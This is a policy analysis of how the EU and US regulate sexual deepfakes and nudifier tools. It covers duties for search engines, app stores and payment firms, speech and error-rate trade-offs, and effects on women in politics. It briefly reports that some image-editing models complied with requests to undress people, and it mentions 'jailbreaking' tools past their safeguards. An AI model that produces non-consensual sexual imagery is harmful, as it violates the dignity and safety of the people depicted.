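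The 15-year sentence is a poor guide to what someone would receive for a deepfake alone, because the man also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene material depicting child sexual abuse. The Act's maximum for publishing a fake of an adult is two years, so the other crimes probably account for most of his sentence. Police would also have had grounds to act on those crimes without the new law.

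The case does show why a weak first response can fail. Local police charged the man with minor offences and released him, and he kept harassing his victims until more women came forward and the FBI took over. He was also the kind of offender criminal law handles best, because the women could identify him and he lived where police could arrest him.

Germany has only a forecast so far, with the government expecting its bill to lead to 3,810 additional proceedings a year, according to Dobler (2026), in *Digitale Gewalt*. Sexual deepfakes will account for only part of that number, because the bill also covers voyeuristic recordings, stalking with trackers and fake accounts. Convictions are likely to be fewer than proceedings, particularly where the person who made the picture is anonymous.

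## The case for making search engines, app stores and payment firms responsible

Prosecutors often cannot identify the person who made a sexual deepfake, and regulators have the same problem with the people who run nudifiers. But these operators rely on search engines, app stores, advertising networks, payment firms and hosting companies to find customers, take payments and stay online. Many of these intermediaries are large businesses that European regulators can reach. Shultz and colleagues want the EU to legally require them to keep nudifiers off their services.

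Other groups largely agree. *Unifying voices worldwide no to nudify*, an appeal from INHOPE, a network of hotlines for reporting child sexual abuse material, calls on companies to ban nudifiers from app stores and hosting services and cut off their payments. AlgorithmWatch's *How to actually protect against digital sexualized violence* makes a similar case about the big platforms, where people advertise the apps and share links to them.

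These groups have strong evidence that the trade uses mainstream companies. It is less certain that operators could not manage without them.

### How customers find the tools

*Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026), by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a London research organisation, is the most detailed account of the trade. In March 2026, ISD researchers found 181 websites where a user could upload a picture of a real person and get back a sexualised image or video. Together they had about 40 million unique visitors a month. The list includes face-swap tools, image editors and clothes-changing tools that lacked safeguards, so an unknown share of visitors had harmless purposes.

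For the ten most popular sites, ISD used estimates from Similarweb to break down 161 million visits between December 2025 and February 2026:

| How visitors arrived | Visits | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 84.5 million | 52.5% |
| Through a search engine | 40.3 million | 25.0% |
| Through a link on another website | 26.0 million | 16.1% |
| Through social media | 5.8 million | 3.6% |
| Through display advertising | 4.4 million | 2.7% |

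If search engines removed these sites from their results, they would close the route behind a quarter of the visits, at least until people found another one. The change would not stop people who visit directly, usually by typing the address, using a bookmark or following a link in a private message, although they must have learned the address somewhere. ISD's *The ecosystem of nonconsensual intimate deepfake tools online* describes an earlier test in which Google, Yahoo and Bing each returned at least one result leading to a nudifier among the first 20 for common search terms.

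Among social networks, YouTube sent the most visitors to the ten sites, at 1.82 million, followed by X with 1.3 million. ISD found YouTube videos promoting particular nudifiers, although YouTube forbids links to sexually explicit sites.

Advertising on Facebook and Instagram, which Meta owns, has attracted more attention. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* counted more than 25,000 nudifier ads on Meta's services in 2025, at least 9,156 of them since 10 September. These ads probably bring few people to the biggest nudifier websites, since Facebook and Instagram together accounted for about 855,000 of the 161 million visits, or half of one per cent. But many of the tools also have apps, and these figures leave out people who tap an ad for an app and go to an app store.

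The DSA requires an ad to show who paid for it. Shultz reports that the American Sunlight Project and Indicator found thousands of nudifier ads on Facebook that named fictitious or unverifiable payers. Ads aimed at Singapore and Taiwan gave details that looked genuine, and most of those advertisers were based in Southeast Asia. Meta could evidently get real names from some of these advertisers when it had to. Shultz concludes that either Meta tolerated false entries in the EU or the rules in Singapore and Taiwan are easier to enforce. He wants platforms to accept ads only from verified businesses based in the countries they target. Verification makes sense, but the location rule is too strict for the EU's single market because it would stop a Portuguese shop from advertising to Germans.

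### Nudifiers in the app stores

The Tech Transparency Project, a US research group, tested whether Apple's and Google's app stores lead people to nudifiers. For *Dangerous by Design*, published in April 2026, its researchers set up new accounts on an iPhone and an Android phone, entered seven search terms and downloaded the top ten apps for each. They then tried to undress AI-generated pictures of women using only the apps' free features. If an app had none, they looked at what it offered paying customers.

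Of the 46 apps that came up in Apple's store, 18 could undress women, as could 20 of the 49 in Google's. For three of the searches, Apple's first result was an ad for such an app, and Apple sells and places those ads itself. Google showed a row of sponsored apps, many of them plainly pornographic. Both stores also suggested search terms that led to more nudifiers. The researchers found 31 nudifiers that the stores listed as suitable for minors.

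The apps had 483 million downloads and 122 million dollars in lifetime revenue, according to the analytics firm AppMagic. *How the AI Deepfake Boom is Outpacing Europe's Safeguards* (Ornelas, 2026) attributes all the downloads to Apple, but the figure covers both stores. Downloads are also a poor measure of how many people made fake nudes, because many of the apps swap faces or edit photos for other purposes. Revenue averages about 25 cents per download, so most users probably never paid.

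The Tech Transparency Project suggests that the stores' share of this money may explain why they were not more vigilant. That seems doubtful, because at the usual commission of 15 to 30 per cent, 122 million dollars would have earned Apple and Google a combined 18 to 37 million dollars over the apps' lifetime, a trivial amount for either company. A simpler explanation is that checking apps costs money and nobody required them to do it.

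Both companies had already received a warning in January, when the same researchers found 55 nudifiers in Google's store and 47 in Apple's, and each company removed more than two dozen, according to Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Report* (2026). Engadget's *Apple and Google reportedly still offer dozens of AI ‘nudify’ apps* put that group's downloads at over 700 million. The January and April download totals cover different lists of apps, so they do not show a decline. After the April findings, Apple removed 15 more apps and Google removed seven.

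ISD also easily found nudifiers in both stores in March, but by June the same search terms no longer returned them. The stores can evidently act when outsiders publish embarrassing findings. The apps may still be available, though, because developers can describe the same product in different words.

### How operators get paid

ISD scanned the 181 websites for the names of payment companies and found Square on 39, Stripe on at least 25 and PayPal on 20. A name or logo does not prove that a company handles a site's payments, and the researchers found no evidence that these firms knew the sites were using their services.

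The researchers then followed the payment process on 28 of the busier sites. Some "pay by card" options led to a service that converts the money into cryptocurrency. The customer sees a familiar card page, but the bank may never check the nudifier itself. At least four of the 28 sites accepted Telegram Stars, the messaging app Telegram's own currency, which people can buy through Apple's and Google's app stores. One site with more than a million monthly visitors accepted 12 cryptocurrencies and recruited people to collect payments through their personal accounts.

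Operators display card logos because customers trust those brands, so losing card payments would probably reduce their sales. But operators route payments through cryptocurrency, which suggests that many have lost ordinary card accounts, or never had them, and are still in business. New duties for card companies might therefore achieve less than supporters expect.

Operators also pay affiliates to bring in customers. One site claims to have paid them more than 2.6 million dollars, at up to 40 per cent of the sales they generate. If that is true, they brought in at least 6.5 million dollars in sales. These commissions may explain why some gateway sites exist. Nobody has yet shown that the owners of these sites receive commissions, but if they do, cutting off the payments would remove the reason for making the sites.

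### Hosts, registrars and model libraries

The websites rely on a small number of technical providers. ISD found that 104 of the 181 used Cloudflare, which makes pages load faster and shields sites from attack. Another 28 used Vercel, a hosting platform. Sixty-five had registered their domain names through Namecheap. A Google service had issued security certificates for 58 per cent of the sites, and browsers warn visitors away from a site without a valid certificate. In Indicator's sample of ten leading nudifiers in 2025, six let customers log in with a Google account.

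There are also fewer operators than sites. The owners of 144 domains had hidden their names in the registration records, but shared icons, contact addresses and servers suggested that at least 12 groups of sites each had a common operator. One of the busiest nudifiers had companies registered in England and Belize, and Estonian law governed its terms of use. It used one company to collect the money and another to provide the service. Suing such a business would be hard, but the firms it relies on could drop it as a customer much more easily.

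Some intermediaries supply the AI itself, such as Hugging Face, a website where developers publish AI models for others to use or download. In July 2026, the research group AI Forensics published a study of the most-used image-editing tools there. The tools complied instantly with requests to undress people, according to Shultz. An estimated 95 per cent of the attempts to sexualise someone were aimed at women and 6.7 per cent at children. The figures total more than 100 per cent, presumably because girls count in both.

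Shultz writes that Hugging Face has no safeguards against this. The company is better placed to act than a payment firm because its staff can test a model before thousands of people use it. But there are many models to test. According to ISD, researchers have found nearly 35,000 downloadable models designed to reproduce real people's likenesses since late 2022, most of them on public model marketplaces.

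### Search results after a seizure

CFAKE was a large public collection of deepfakes whose domain was seized in June 2026. Shultz used the seizure to test whether a site's search results disappear when the site does. In July he found 47 leftover records in Google, all from CFAKE.

In late September, nearly four months after the seizure, Shultz and colleagues still got results from CFAKE for ten MEPs and from the domains seized in New York for ten. The two groups may overlap. In all, 26 MEPs had records from removed domains, so at least six had records from other closed sites.

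Shultz overstates the July search by calling it a controlled test. Without a count from before the seizure, nobody can tell whether the 47 records were most of what Google had listed or a small remainder. The September figure counts people instead of records, so it doesn't show how quickly the results are disappearing. The searches show that a site's results can stay in Google for months after the site is seized.

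Seizing a domain and removing its pages from search results involve different companies. To seize a domain, an authority usually obtains an order against the registrar, or against the registry that manages all names with the same ending, such as .com. That company then hands over control of the name, and nobody has to tell Google. Google's index records what its software found on earlier visits, so a result normally disappears only when the software revisits the address and finds the page gone, or when someone asks Google to remove it. If every address on a seized site now shows a notice from prosecutors, the software may register the pages as still existing.

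Seizing a domain name also leaves the files on the operator's server, unless the authority seizes the server too, so the operator can put the same images online under a new name.

### Whom the DSA binds

Under Article 34 of the DSA, platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the systemic risks of their services, including gender-based violence and harm to civic discourse. They must also take reasonable measures against the risks they find. Shultz and colleagues argue that the large gap between women and men in the September audit, which grew with political seniority, fits both kinds of risk.

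The duty applies to Google Search but not to the 200 sites in their audit, which are far too small. They write that these sites only have to respond to notices under Article 16. Even that duty may not apply to some of them, because Article 16 covers services that store content for their users, and an operator who writes every page of a gateway site may not be providing such a service. The company that rents out the server space is, so an MEP could send her notice there instead. Domain registrars have no duty to run a notice system, and the DSA does not cover payment firms.

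Article 26 requires all but small platforms to show who paid for an ad, and very large platforms must also keep a public archive of ads. The brief by Shultz and colleagues overstates the difference between platforms when it says that only very large ones must declare who is behind a nudifier ad.

The rules also require very large services to give researchers data about systemic risks, which helps outsiders look for nudifiers. AlgorithmWatch uses this data along with reports from the public, but complains in *Let's Stop Nudification Apps Together!* that X refuses access.

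### What Agora proposes

Agora's simplest proposal is automatic de-indexing, which would require search engines to remove all results from a domain once authorities have seized it. This would have removed such results for 26 MEPs, but it would have taken at most nine of them out of the count of 50. The other 17 also had dead results, which come from sites that no authority is known to have closed.

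Shultz and colleagues also want due-diligence duties for app stores, payment providers, hosts and domain registrars. A payment firm, for example, would have to find out what a new customer sells, check again if complaints arrive, and close the account if the business turns out to be a nudifier. They suggest writing these duties into the Digital Fairness Act, a planned EU law to protect consumers online.

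To enforce the duties, they propose "failure to prevent" liability on the British model. In the best-known example, bribery, a company commits an offence if someone acting for it pays a bribe to win it business, unless it can show that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. Prosecutors don't have to prove that a director knew. A similar offence for nudifiers would answer intermediaries' usual defence that nobody told them.

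But the British bribery offence makes a company liable for people who perform services for it, such as employees and agents. A nudifier is a customer of its payment firm or host and does nothing on that firm's behalf. Making companies liable for their customers' crimes would go much further than copying the British offence, and lawmakers would need to specify how much checking is enough.

The last group of proposals would reduce the work victims have to do. Regulators would act on their own initiative, and stronger rules on collective redress would make it easier for women depicted on the same site to bring a joint claim.

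### The Commission's questions and the companies' answers

The Commission started with the companies that Article 34 already covers. On 2 December it sent requests for information to Google Play, Google Search, Apple's App Store and Meta. The Commission says it asked whether they had properly assessed the risk of fuelling gender-based violence and what they were doing to stop users, including minors, from downloading illegal apps. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* that the four services must also explain how the apps reach users through them.

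A request for information is an early step and does not mean the Commission has found a violation. YouTube was not among the four recipients, although it sent more than twice as many visitors to the top ten sites as Facebook and Instagram combined. No payment firm, host or registrar received a request either, because Article 34 does not apply to them.

The MEPs' November letter had asked for more, including a wider case against Meta over nudifier ads. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green who started the letter with Lena Schilling, said Meta was still earning money from ads for these tools, according to Grüne. In the United States, a coalition of 55 civil society groups wants state attorneys general to take legal action against Apple and Google, according to EPIC (2026), a privacy group in the coalition.

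None of the companies appears to have answered the Commission in public by early December. Their earlier statements and rules give some idea of their position:

- Google says that it investigates when someone reports a violation and that it had suspended many of the apps in the April study. Its rules forbid apps that claim to undress people.
- Apple forbids "overtly sexual or pornographic material" in its store. It declined to comment on the April study.
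- Meta made a public commitment in 2025 to act against the promotion of nudifiers, but ISD found more than 600 identical ads aimed at British users between April and July of that year.

In its answer, Google describes a system that begins when someone outside the company makes a report, but Article 34 requires a company to look for the risk itself. Neither Apple nor Google told the Tech Transparency Project how the apps had passed review or what happens to the revenue from apps that break the rules.

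### Costs and mistakes

Automatic de-indexing would take little work, because an authority has already examined the site and search engines would need only a list of domains. However, lawmakers would have to decide whose seizures count. If European search engines had to follow every foreign authority, a government could remove websites that criticize it from their results by seizing the domains. Requiring an EU authority to confirm each foreign seizure would prevent that but cause some delay.

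Checking apps takes more work. Lejla Podgoršek of AlgorithmWatch told Ornelas that many nudifiers look like something else at first, such as a romantic companion app. Even developers may not know what their products can do. One told the Tech Transparency Project they had "no idea" that the Grok model inside an app could produce such extreme images, and then tightened the settings. When the researchers tested Grok's own app, it refused to undress women.

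An app store could test apps as the researchers did, by uploading a picture and seeing what came back. The researchers covered fewer than 100 apps across Apple's and Google's stores. The companies would have many more to check, but they could limit the test to apps that create or edit images.

Payment firms and registrars know much less about the product, and they have so many customers that even a small error rate would harm many lawful businesses. Suppose a payment firm has a million customers, 200 of them nudifiers, and its automatic check wrongly flags one lawful business in a thousand. The check would flag about 1,000 lawful businesses, five for every nudifier. If closing an account is cheaper than investigating it, and the firm risks punishment only for missing a nudifier, many of the 1,000 could lose their accounts. Lawful adult businesses and fashion companies that use clothes-changing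 software would be at risk. Requiring firms to have a person review each case and to hear appeals would reduce the damage but raise the cost.

### What operators could do instead

ISD expects that decisions by a few providers could disrupt a disproportionate share of the trade, but it warns that operators can move quickly because they build their sites with standard software that runs almost anywhere. If Cloudflare dropped the 104 sites it serves, they would become slower and easier to attack, but most could find another provider within days. Providers would have to act together and keep doing so, and operators could still move to small companies in countries that ignore European complaints.

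App stores are probably the hardest intermediary to replace. Most people install apps only from the two big stores, so an app that loses its place there loses most of its new customers. Search engines are the next hardest, because there are only a few large ones and they bring in a quarter of the visits to the biggest sites. Hosts, registrars and payment firms have many more competitors, and operators have already shown that they can do business without ordinary card payments. The EU would therefore get more from enforcing the DSA against Apple and Google than from most of the new duties Agora proposes.

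Gateway sites are an exception because the nudifier ban and Article 34 largely don't cover them. A duty on hosts and registrars is one of the few measures that could take down the pages about 22 MEPs, but lawmakers would have to define what makes such a page unlawful when its only pictures are official portraits.

Someone who has already downloaded an AI model can make deepfakes without using search engines, app stores or payment firms. ISD found that links from Telegram channels led mostly to open-source AI tools and technology news rather than to commercial nudifiers, and that discussions on the forum 4chan pointed people to guides and free software. But running a model at home takes suitable hardware and some skill, and the millions of visits to commercial sites suggest that many people lack these or prefer not to bother. Duties on intermediaries would probably deter those people more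 than the experienced users who make fakes of politicians on request.

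## The case for caution on speech and legal certainty

The groups that urge caution have no sympathy for nudifiers, but they object to how lawmakers wrote the rules and to the mistakes they expect platforms and regulators to make in applying them. Their fullest statement in Europe is *The AI Omnibus* (2026), in which European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, and eight partners including Amnesty International call the harm "real and severe". The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) and 11 other US groups took a similar position in *Concerns Regarding the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), a letter asking senators to change the bill.

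These groups do not speak for the industry. AlgorithmWatch signed EDRi's paper, and its head of tech research, Oliver Marsh, complained to the EESC, an EU advisory committee, that companies resist safeguards by arguing that safeguards hold back technology.

### A late ban and an uncertain standard

The Council and the Parliament added the ban on nudifiers only in March 2026, each in its own draft, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Rights groups complained that the package passed in seven months without an impact assessment, the usual official study of a law's costs and side effects, ComplexDiscovery reported in *EU rewrites the AI Act's clock and bans nudification tools* (2026).

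EDRi argues that the AI Act already provided a proper route to a ban. Article 112 lets the Commission propose changes to the list of banned practices every year, which would have left time to consult the people affected. EDRi also feared that a popular ban would make the rest of the package look better than it was. The package also postponed safeguards for high-risk AI by up to 16 months, so MEPs could not vote for the ban without voting for the delay. In June, 423 MEPs voted in favour, 57 against, and 174 abstained.

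The complaint about vagueness matters more in practice. Anyone who offers a general image generator needs "reasonable and adequate" safeguards, but ComplexDiscovery points out that the measures in the recitals are only examples. A small developer whose filter stops 99 per cent of attempts cannot tell whether that is enough. The Commission's guidelines are still a draft, and in June only eight member states had named a national regulator to ask, Tech Policy Press reported. Luxembourg's regulators had no power to enforce the AI Act until the country's parliament passed a law. With this uncertainty and the risk of large fines, a cautious developer will probably block too much.

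Supporters reply that the earlier law was no clearer. McNamara told Heinz that there had been "a big lack of legal certainty", because data protection, image rights and platform liability each covered part of the problem. However, *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* (Seck and Maier, 2026) reports that authorities opened investigations into X almost at once under existing law, though a case against one large platform does little about hundreds of small sites. A separate bill would almost certainly have taken longer than the Omnibus, which Child Helpline International's *EU Agrees to Ban AI Nudifying Tools and AI-Generated CSAM* describes as a key opportunity for groups that had been seeking a ban.

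The final text also addresses part of EDRi's objection. The network does not want developers to be liable just because someone can "jailbreak" a general tool, or trick it into ignoring its safeguards. The law excludes results that require significant technical changes to the tool, and Cuatrecasas notes that the final wording is more detailed than either of the March drafts. EDRi accepts that the distinction matters in theory but remains wary of how authorities will apply it. The law clearly covers sites that advertise undressing, so the uncertainty is about general tools with imperfect filters, and good final guidelines could remove much of it.

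### Deleting first and checking later

The American critics focus on the removal duty in the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The Act's criminal provisions have exceptions for consensual commercial pornography and for matters of public concern, but the CDT letter points out that the removal duty has neither. A platform might therefore have to delete a picture that nobody could be prosecuted for posting. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group that signed the letter, expects people to use false reports against satire, journalism and political speech. It argues that small sites will not be able to investigate a claim within 48 hours.

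The TAKE IT DOWN Act's incentives favor removal. A platform that wrongly keeps an image up risks a penalty of up to 53,088 dollars. If it wrongly takes one down in good faith, the Act protects it from liability as long as the picture reasonably appeared to be a non-consensual intimate image, according to WilmerHale's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Goes Live* (2026). If a moderator sees a one in 100 chance that the Act covers a reported post, keeping it up has an expected cost of up to 531 dollars, more than most individual posts are worth to a platform, while deleting it costs almost nothing.

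Both sides cite the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), under which US platforms have removed reported copyright violations since the late 1990s. In a coalition letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), supporters of the new duty wrote that Congress had modelled it on the DMCA system, which had survived in court for more than 25 years. They added that victims must make the report themselves, which should limit abuse. Critics answer that people abuse the copyright system too. Gizmodo reported more than 30,000 false copyright notices between June 2019 and January 2020. That is abuse on a large scale, but judging how common it is would require the total number of notices.

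The new duty also lacks protections that the DMCA has. Under that copyright law, a user can send a counter-notice to have a post restored, and someone who knowingly makes a false claim may have to pay damages. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms*, published the day the duty took effect, explains that the TAKE IT DOWN Act does not require platforms to offer an appeal and sets no penalty for bad-faith reports.

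The best evidence for a legal duty comes from an experiment on X. *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?* (Hindi, 2026) describes how researchers led by Qiwei Li at the University of Michigan uploaded 50 AI-generated nudes of people who do not exist. They reported 25 as copyright violations and 25 under X's own policy on non-consensual nudity. X removed all 25 images reported for copyright within 25 hours, and none of the others in three weeks. The test took place before the 48-hour duty applied, but its results make it hard to argue that voluntary policies are enough.

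The same result should also worry supporters of the duty. X accepted 25 claims from researchers posing as the people in the pictures, who did not exist. Its checks on who was complaining were evidently weak or absent, so a dishonest claim might also have succeeded. Li concludes both that legal pressure works and that fast mandatory removal risks taking down other material.

Nobody appears to have published a count of wrongful removals since the duty took effect on 19 May 2026, and the law does not require platforms to report one. The Techdirt article called for platforms to publish the number of requests they receive, reject and later reverse, but said reports for the first half of 2026 might come too soon. Any figures in those reports would cover only six weeks. The prediction of widespread censorship is therefore neither confirmed nor refuted.

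### Private messages and lawful sexual images

The Act exempts email but does not mention private messages or cloud storage. The CDT letter's signatories worried most about how this would affect end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and the recipient read a message. A provider cannot remove a picture it cannot see, so it would have to either break the law or scan pictures before encrypting them. Senator Ron Wyden supported removing such images once a provider is notified and did not oppose the bill, but he raised the same fear about encryption in the Congressional Record (2024). Congress did not add the exemption the groups wanted.

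The danger to private messaging may be smaller than critics feared. The Techdirt article, although very critical of the law, describes the services the law covers as public-facing platforms, which would exclude private messaging. The FTC could settle the matter by confirming that private messaging is excluded.

In the EU, Article 8 of the DSA forbids any general obligation on intermediaries to monitor what their users store or send. The nudifier ban does not require anyone to read private messages either, but it does push companies to check what people ask their image generators to make. These checks reduce users' privacy somewhat, though much less than scanning their chats would, since a generator running on a company's servers has to process the request anyway.

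EDRi is also concerned about lawful sexual material. It says a broad ban could affect, among others, sex workers, sexual health information, researchers and people who test systems for weaknesses. The AI Act allows images of consenting adults, but blocking all nudity is cheaper than checking consent. A sex worker who wants to edit pictures of herself may find that every mainstream tool refuses, though some already refused before the ban, so it is only partly responsible.

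EDRi also objects that the ban emphasises identifiable people and body parts when the real issue is consent. This objection is less persuasive, because lack of consent is already one of the ban's conditions. Belén Luna Sanz, a women's rights advocate whom ComplexDiscovery quotes, makes nearly the opposite complaint, that lawmakers made it harder for victims to get protection by requiring that the person be identifiable.

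EDRi's complaint may apply better to Minnesota's law, which forbids website operators and software developers to let users make realistic images of an intimate body part that the original photograph did not show. MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) mentions no exception for people who consent. Penalties can reach 500,000 dollars, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). xAI, which develops Grok, sued in July on free speech grounds. Its complaint mentioned colouring pages of dinosaurs, and the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2026) replied that the ban does not apply to a T. rex. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, condemned nudifiers and Grok but called the law "ridiculously overbroad".

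In September a federal judge refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. On 2 October an appeals court suspended the law while the case continues, in a one-sentence order that gave no reasons. Neither court ruled on whether the law violates freedom of speech.

Texas has a narrower rule. Fortune (2026) reported that a site or app owner there is liable for a nudified image if they knew the person had not consented, or if they failed to remove it promptly once told. Developers can understand this rule more easily than a requirement for "adequate" safeguards. But it gives owners a reason to avoid finding out, and it leaves victims to discover the images themselves.

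### Politicians as lawmakers and victims

The last objection concerns who benefits. EFF argues that the US law gives powerful people a new tool for removing speech they dislike. According to the Techdirt article, President Trump vowed to use it against unflattering speech about himself. Republican commissioners lead the FTC, which enforces the law. Miers (2025) writes in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* that the signing ceremony looked like a thinly veiled threat. In Europe, MEPs have staff, lawyers and a president who raises their case in the chamber, while a pupil whose classmates pass round a fake nude has none of these.

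EDRi makes a subtler version of the point, arguing that lawmakers show a "selective recognition of harms" by acting on abuses that attract political and media attention and overlooking others. It gives the example of software that supposedly reads people's emotions, which the AI Act still allows police and migration authorities to use. EDRi adds that this does not make sexual deepfakes a secondary issue.

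The laws' history mostly contradicts the idea that politicians wrote them for themselves. The US law began with two high school students whose classmates had made fake nudes of them, as Miers acknowledges. The EU ban followed the Grok scandal and became law before anyone had counted the MEPs affected. The Senate Commerce Committee's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act*, a list of the bill's supporters, includes the anti-sexual-violence organisation RAINN and the charity behind StopNCII, a service that helps victims stop the spread of their images. But the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, a victims' advocacy group that campaigns for laws against this abuse, declined to support the bill, according to Reason's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act's Good Intentions*.

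Most of the rules also apply equally to everyone, though the EU directive allows a harsher sentence when an offender targets a public representative. Treatment is less equal in practice, because a politician can get a platform's attention much faster than a pupil can. A deadline that applies to every report should narrow that gap, if someone enforces it for people who are not famous.

### Three pictures of one minister

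Suppose three pictures of the same minister appear online, all made with AI and without her consent. The first is a crude cartoon of her naked. The second is a lifelike parody of her asleep, fully dressed, on a pile of banknotes. The third is a lifelike fake nude.

| Rule | Cartoon | Clothed parody | Fake nude |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban on nudifiers | No, not realistic | No, not intimate | Yes, for the supplier of the tool |
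| EU directive on sharing | No | No | If public and likely to cause serious harm; unclear if there is no sexual act |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | No | No | Yes, a crime to publish, and removal within 48 hours |
| Denmark's proposed right over one's likeness | No | No, if the exception for satire applies | Yes |
| AI Act duty to label deepfakes | No | Yes, in a lighter form for obvious satire | Yes, but a label does not make it lawful |

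The EU ban distinguishes quite well between drawings and photorealistic images. An artist can still draw a minister as the naked emperor in Andersen's tale, but a photorealistic version could fall under the ban, because the conditions Cuatrecasas sets out include no exception for satire. This limits satirists, though they can make the same point with a drawing.

A clothed parody is more likely to fall under election laws than under laws on sexual images. Minnesota has a separate ban on political deepfakes, which X challenged in 2025. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein said in MPR News' *Elon Musk's social media platform X sues Minnesota over political deepfake ban* (2025) that the courts would very likely strike it down. Lawmakers who want rules on sexual deepfakes to survive have good reason to keep them separate from rules on political ones.

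A false report could still get either of the first two pictures removed. An aide could report the cartoon as an intimate image, and a hurried moderator or an automatic filter might delete it. Most of the remaining disagreement is about such mistakes.

### Error rates, decisions and appeals

Almost nobody in this debate defends the third picture, but the two sides differ over how many mistakes are acceptable in removing it. In a hypothetical case, a platform receives 1,000 reports, of which 950 are genuine. If it removes everything reported, it deletes 50 lawful posts. Careful checks might let it catch 40 of the false reports, but it might also turn away 38 real victims who could not prove their case. Civil liberties groups and victims' groups could agree on these numbers and still prefer different policies.

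They also disagree about who should decide. Under both systems, the platform's staff or software makes the first decision. The law firm ZwillGen notes that the US law gives platforms little guidance on evidence, although people may dispute whether consent existed, whether someone withdrew it or how far it went. Those disputes will arise more often over real images than over a fake nude of a minister, who is unlikely to have agreed to one. Adult performers may therefore suffer more wrongful removals than satirists. *Mapping the Burden* (Harlan, Jo and Crockett, 2026) found that platforms describe this abuse in inconsistent terms, which gives victims their own reason to want clearer rules.

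The EU has a better appeals system than the United States. Under the DSA, all but small platforms must let users contest a removal, may not leave the decision on the complaint to software alone, and must suspend people who frequently send plainly unfounded reports. Users can also go to an independent dispute body. The United States does not require platforms to offer an appeal, though it does set a fixed deadline for removal, which the EU lacks.

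Lawmakers could combine quick removal with notice to the person who posted the picture and prompt human review. The picture would stay offline during the review. If it is a fake nude, that delay would do the poster almost no harm, while restoring it too early could do lasting harm to the person depicted. But even a few days offline could defeat the purpose of a clothed parody posted in the last week of an election campaign, so the review would need a deadline as short as the one for removal.

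## Whether sexual deepfakes drive women out of politics

How many wrongful removals a society should accept depends partly on how much harm the images do. If sexual deepfakes lead women to leave politics or never enter it, they harm voters as well as the women depicted, because voters lose representatives they might have chosen. That would strengthen the case for short deadlines and new duties for intermediaries, despite their drawbacks. The question also matters for the DSA's duty to assess risks to civic discourse.

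Wesolowski and Ali (2026) treated the effect as established in *Fact check*, an article for the German broadcaster DW, writing that the trend is discouraging women from political life. Clare McGlynn, a law professor at Durham University, predicted in an interview with Döll for *How sexually explicit deepfakes undermine democracy and women’s role in the EU* (2024) that more women and girls would be reluctant to go into politics.

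The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) is more careful. In a briefing last updated on 29 October, it wrote that AI-driven pressure on women online "can hamper their democratic participation". It also described sexualised attacks on women in public roles as designed to deter them. Even if that is the attackers' aim, it does not show how often they succeed.

### What affected politicians have said

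The day after Agora presented its study, Lena Schilling told Euronews that the people who made nude deepfakes of her had tried to take her "dignity away" (*MEP describes ‘immense shock’ after finding nude deepfakes of herself*, 2026). A week earlier, she had told APA-OTS that democracy has a problem if women must expect fake nudes of themselves as soon as they enter politics. She said she was angry for herself and for every young woman wondering whether to go into politics.

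Schilling did not withdraw. She helped start both letters to the Commission and made her own case part of the campaign. Giorgia Meloni, Italy's prime minister, sued two men for defamation over explicit deepfake videos and took time away from her duties to testify, as Stephan recounts. In May 2026 she spoke out again after another sexualised fake of her went viral. Penny Mordaunt, a former British minister, said that the people behind such images "don't realise the consequences in the real world", according to a press article in the AI Incident Database.

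Stephan collected other accounts that describe these consequences in more detail:

- Cara Hunter, a politician in Northern Ireland, was weeks away from the 2022 election when a fake video of her spread on WhatsApp. She had to decide whether to deny it at once or wait until after the vote. She called it the most horrific and stressful time of her life, and it still affected her three years later.
- Azma Bukhari, a provincial information minister in Pakistan, stayed out of public view for days after a fake video appeared. She later took the case to the High Court in Lahore.
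- Svitlana Zalishchuk, then a member of Ukraine's parliament, became the subject of crudely altered nude pictures after a speech at the United Nations. Months later a journalist asked her whether she had really run naked through the streets of Kyiv.
- Sabrina Javellana, a city commissioner in Florida, made her social media accounts private, changed how she dressed in public and stopped walking alone at night. She then decided not to seek re-election, although she was confident of winning.

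The clearest case of a woman leaving politics because of sexual deepfakes is Javellana's. Someone had made them from pictures on her personal Instagram account, and she could not afford a lawyer to pursue each person responsible. Meloni had far greater resources. If local politicians are the most likely to leave, the audits of national parliaments and MEPs covered the level of politics where leaving is probably least common.

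These accounts are strong evidence of distress, but they can't show how often women leave politics. Journalists can easily find politicians who stay and fight, but those who decide not to stand again may never say why.

### What the surveys measured

Campaigners mostly rely on surveys. Shultz and his co-authors cite HateAid's research. Davies's *'Virtual rape': AI and deepfakes are silencing women in public life* reports on a large study for UN Women, the United Nations body for gender equality. The 2016 survey of women parliamentarians came from the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), the global organisation of national parliaments.

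| Survey | Who answered | Finding | Abuse covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateAid | Women in politics affected by digital violence | 22% had considered leaving political work completely | Digital violence in general |
| UN Women, late 2025 | More than 640 women in public-facing roles in 119 countries | 41% had censored themselves on social media, 19% at work | Online violence in general |
| IPU, 2016 | 55 women parliamentarians from 39 countries | 42% had seen extremely humiliating or sexually charged images of themselves on social media | Such images, including doctored nudes |
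| Global survey cited by Stephan | 14,000 girls and young women | Half had faced harassment for their political opinions, and a fifth of those censored themselves online | Harassment in general |

None of these figures measures how many women left politics, or decided not to enter it, because of sexual deepfakes.

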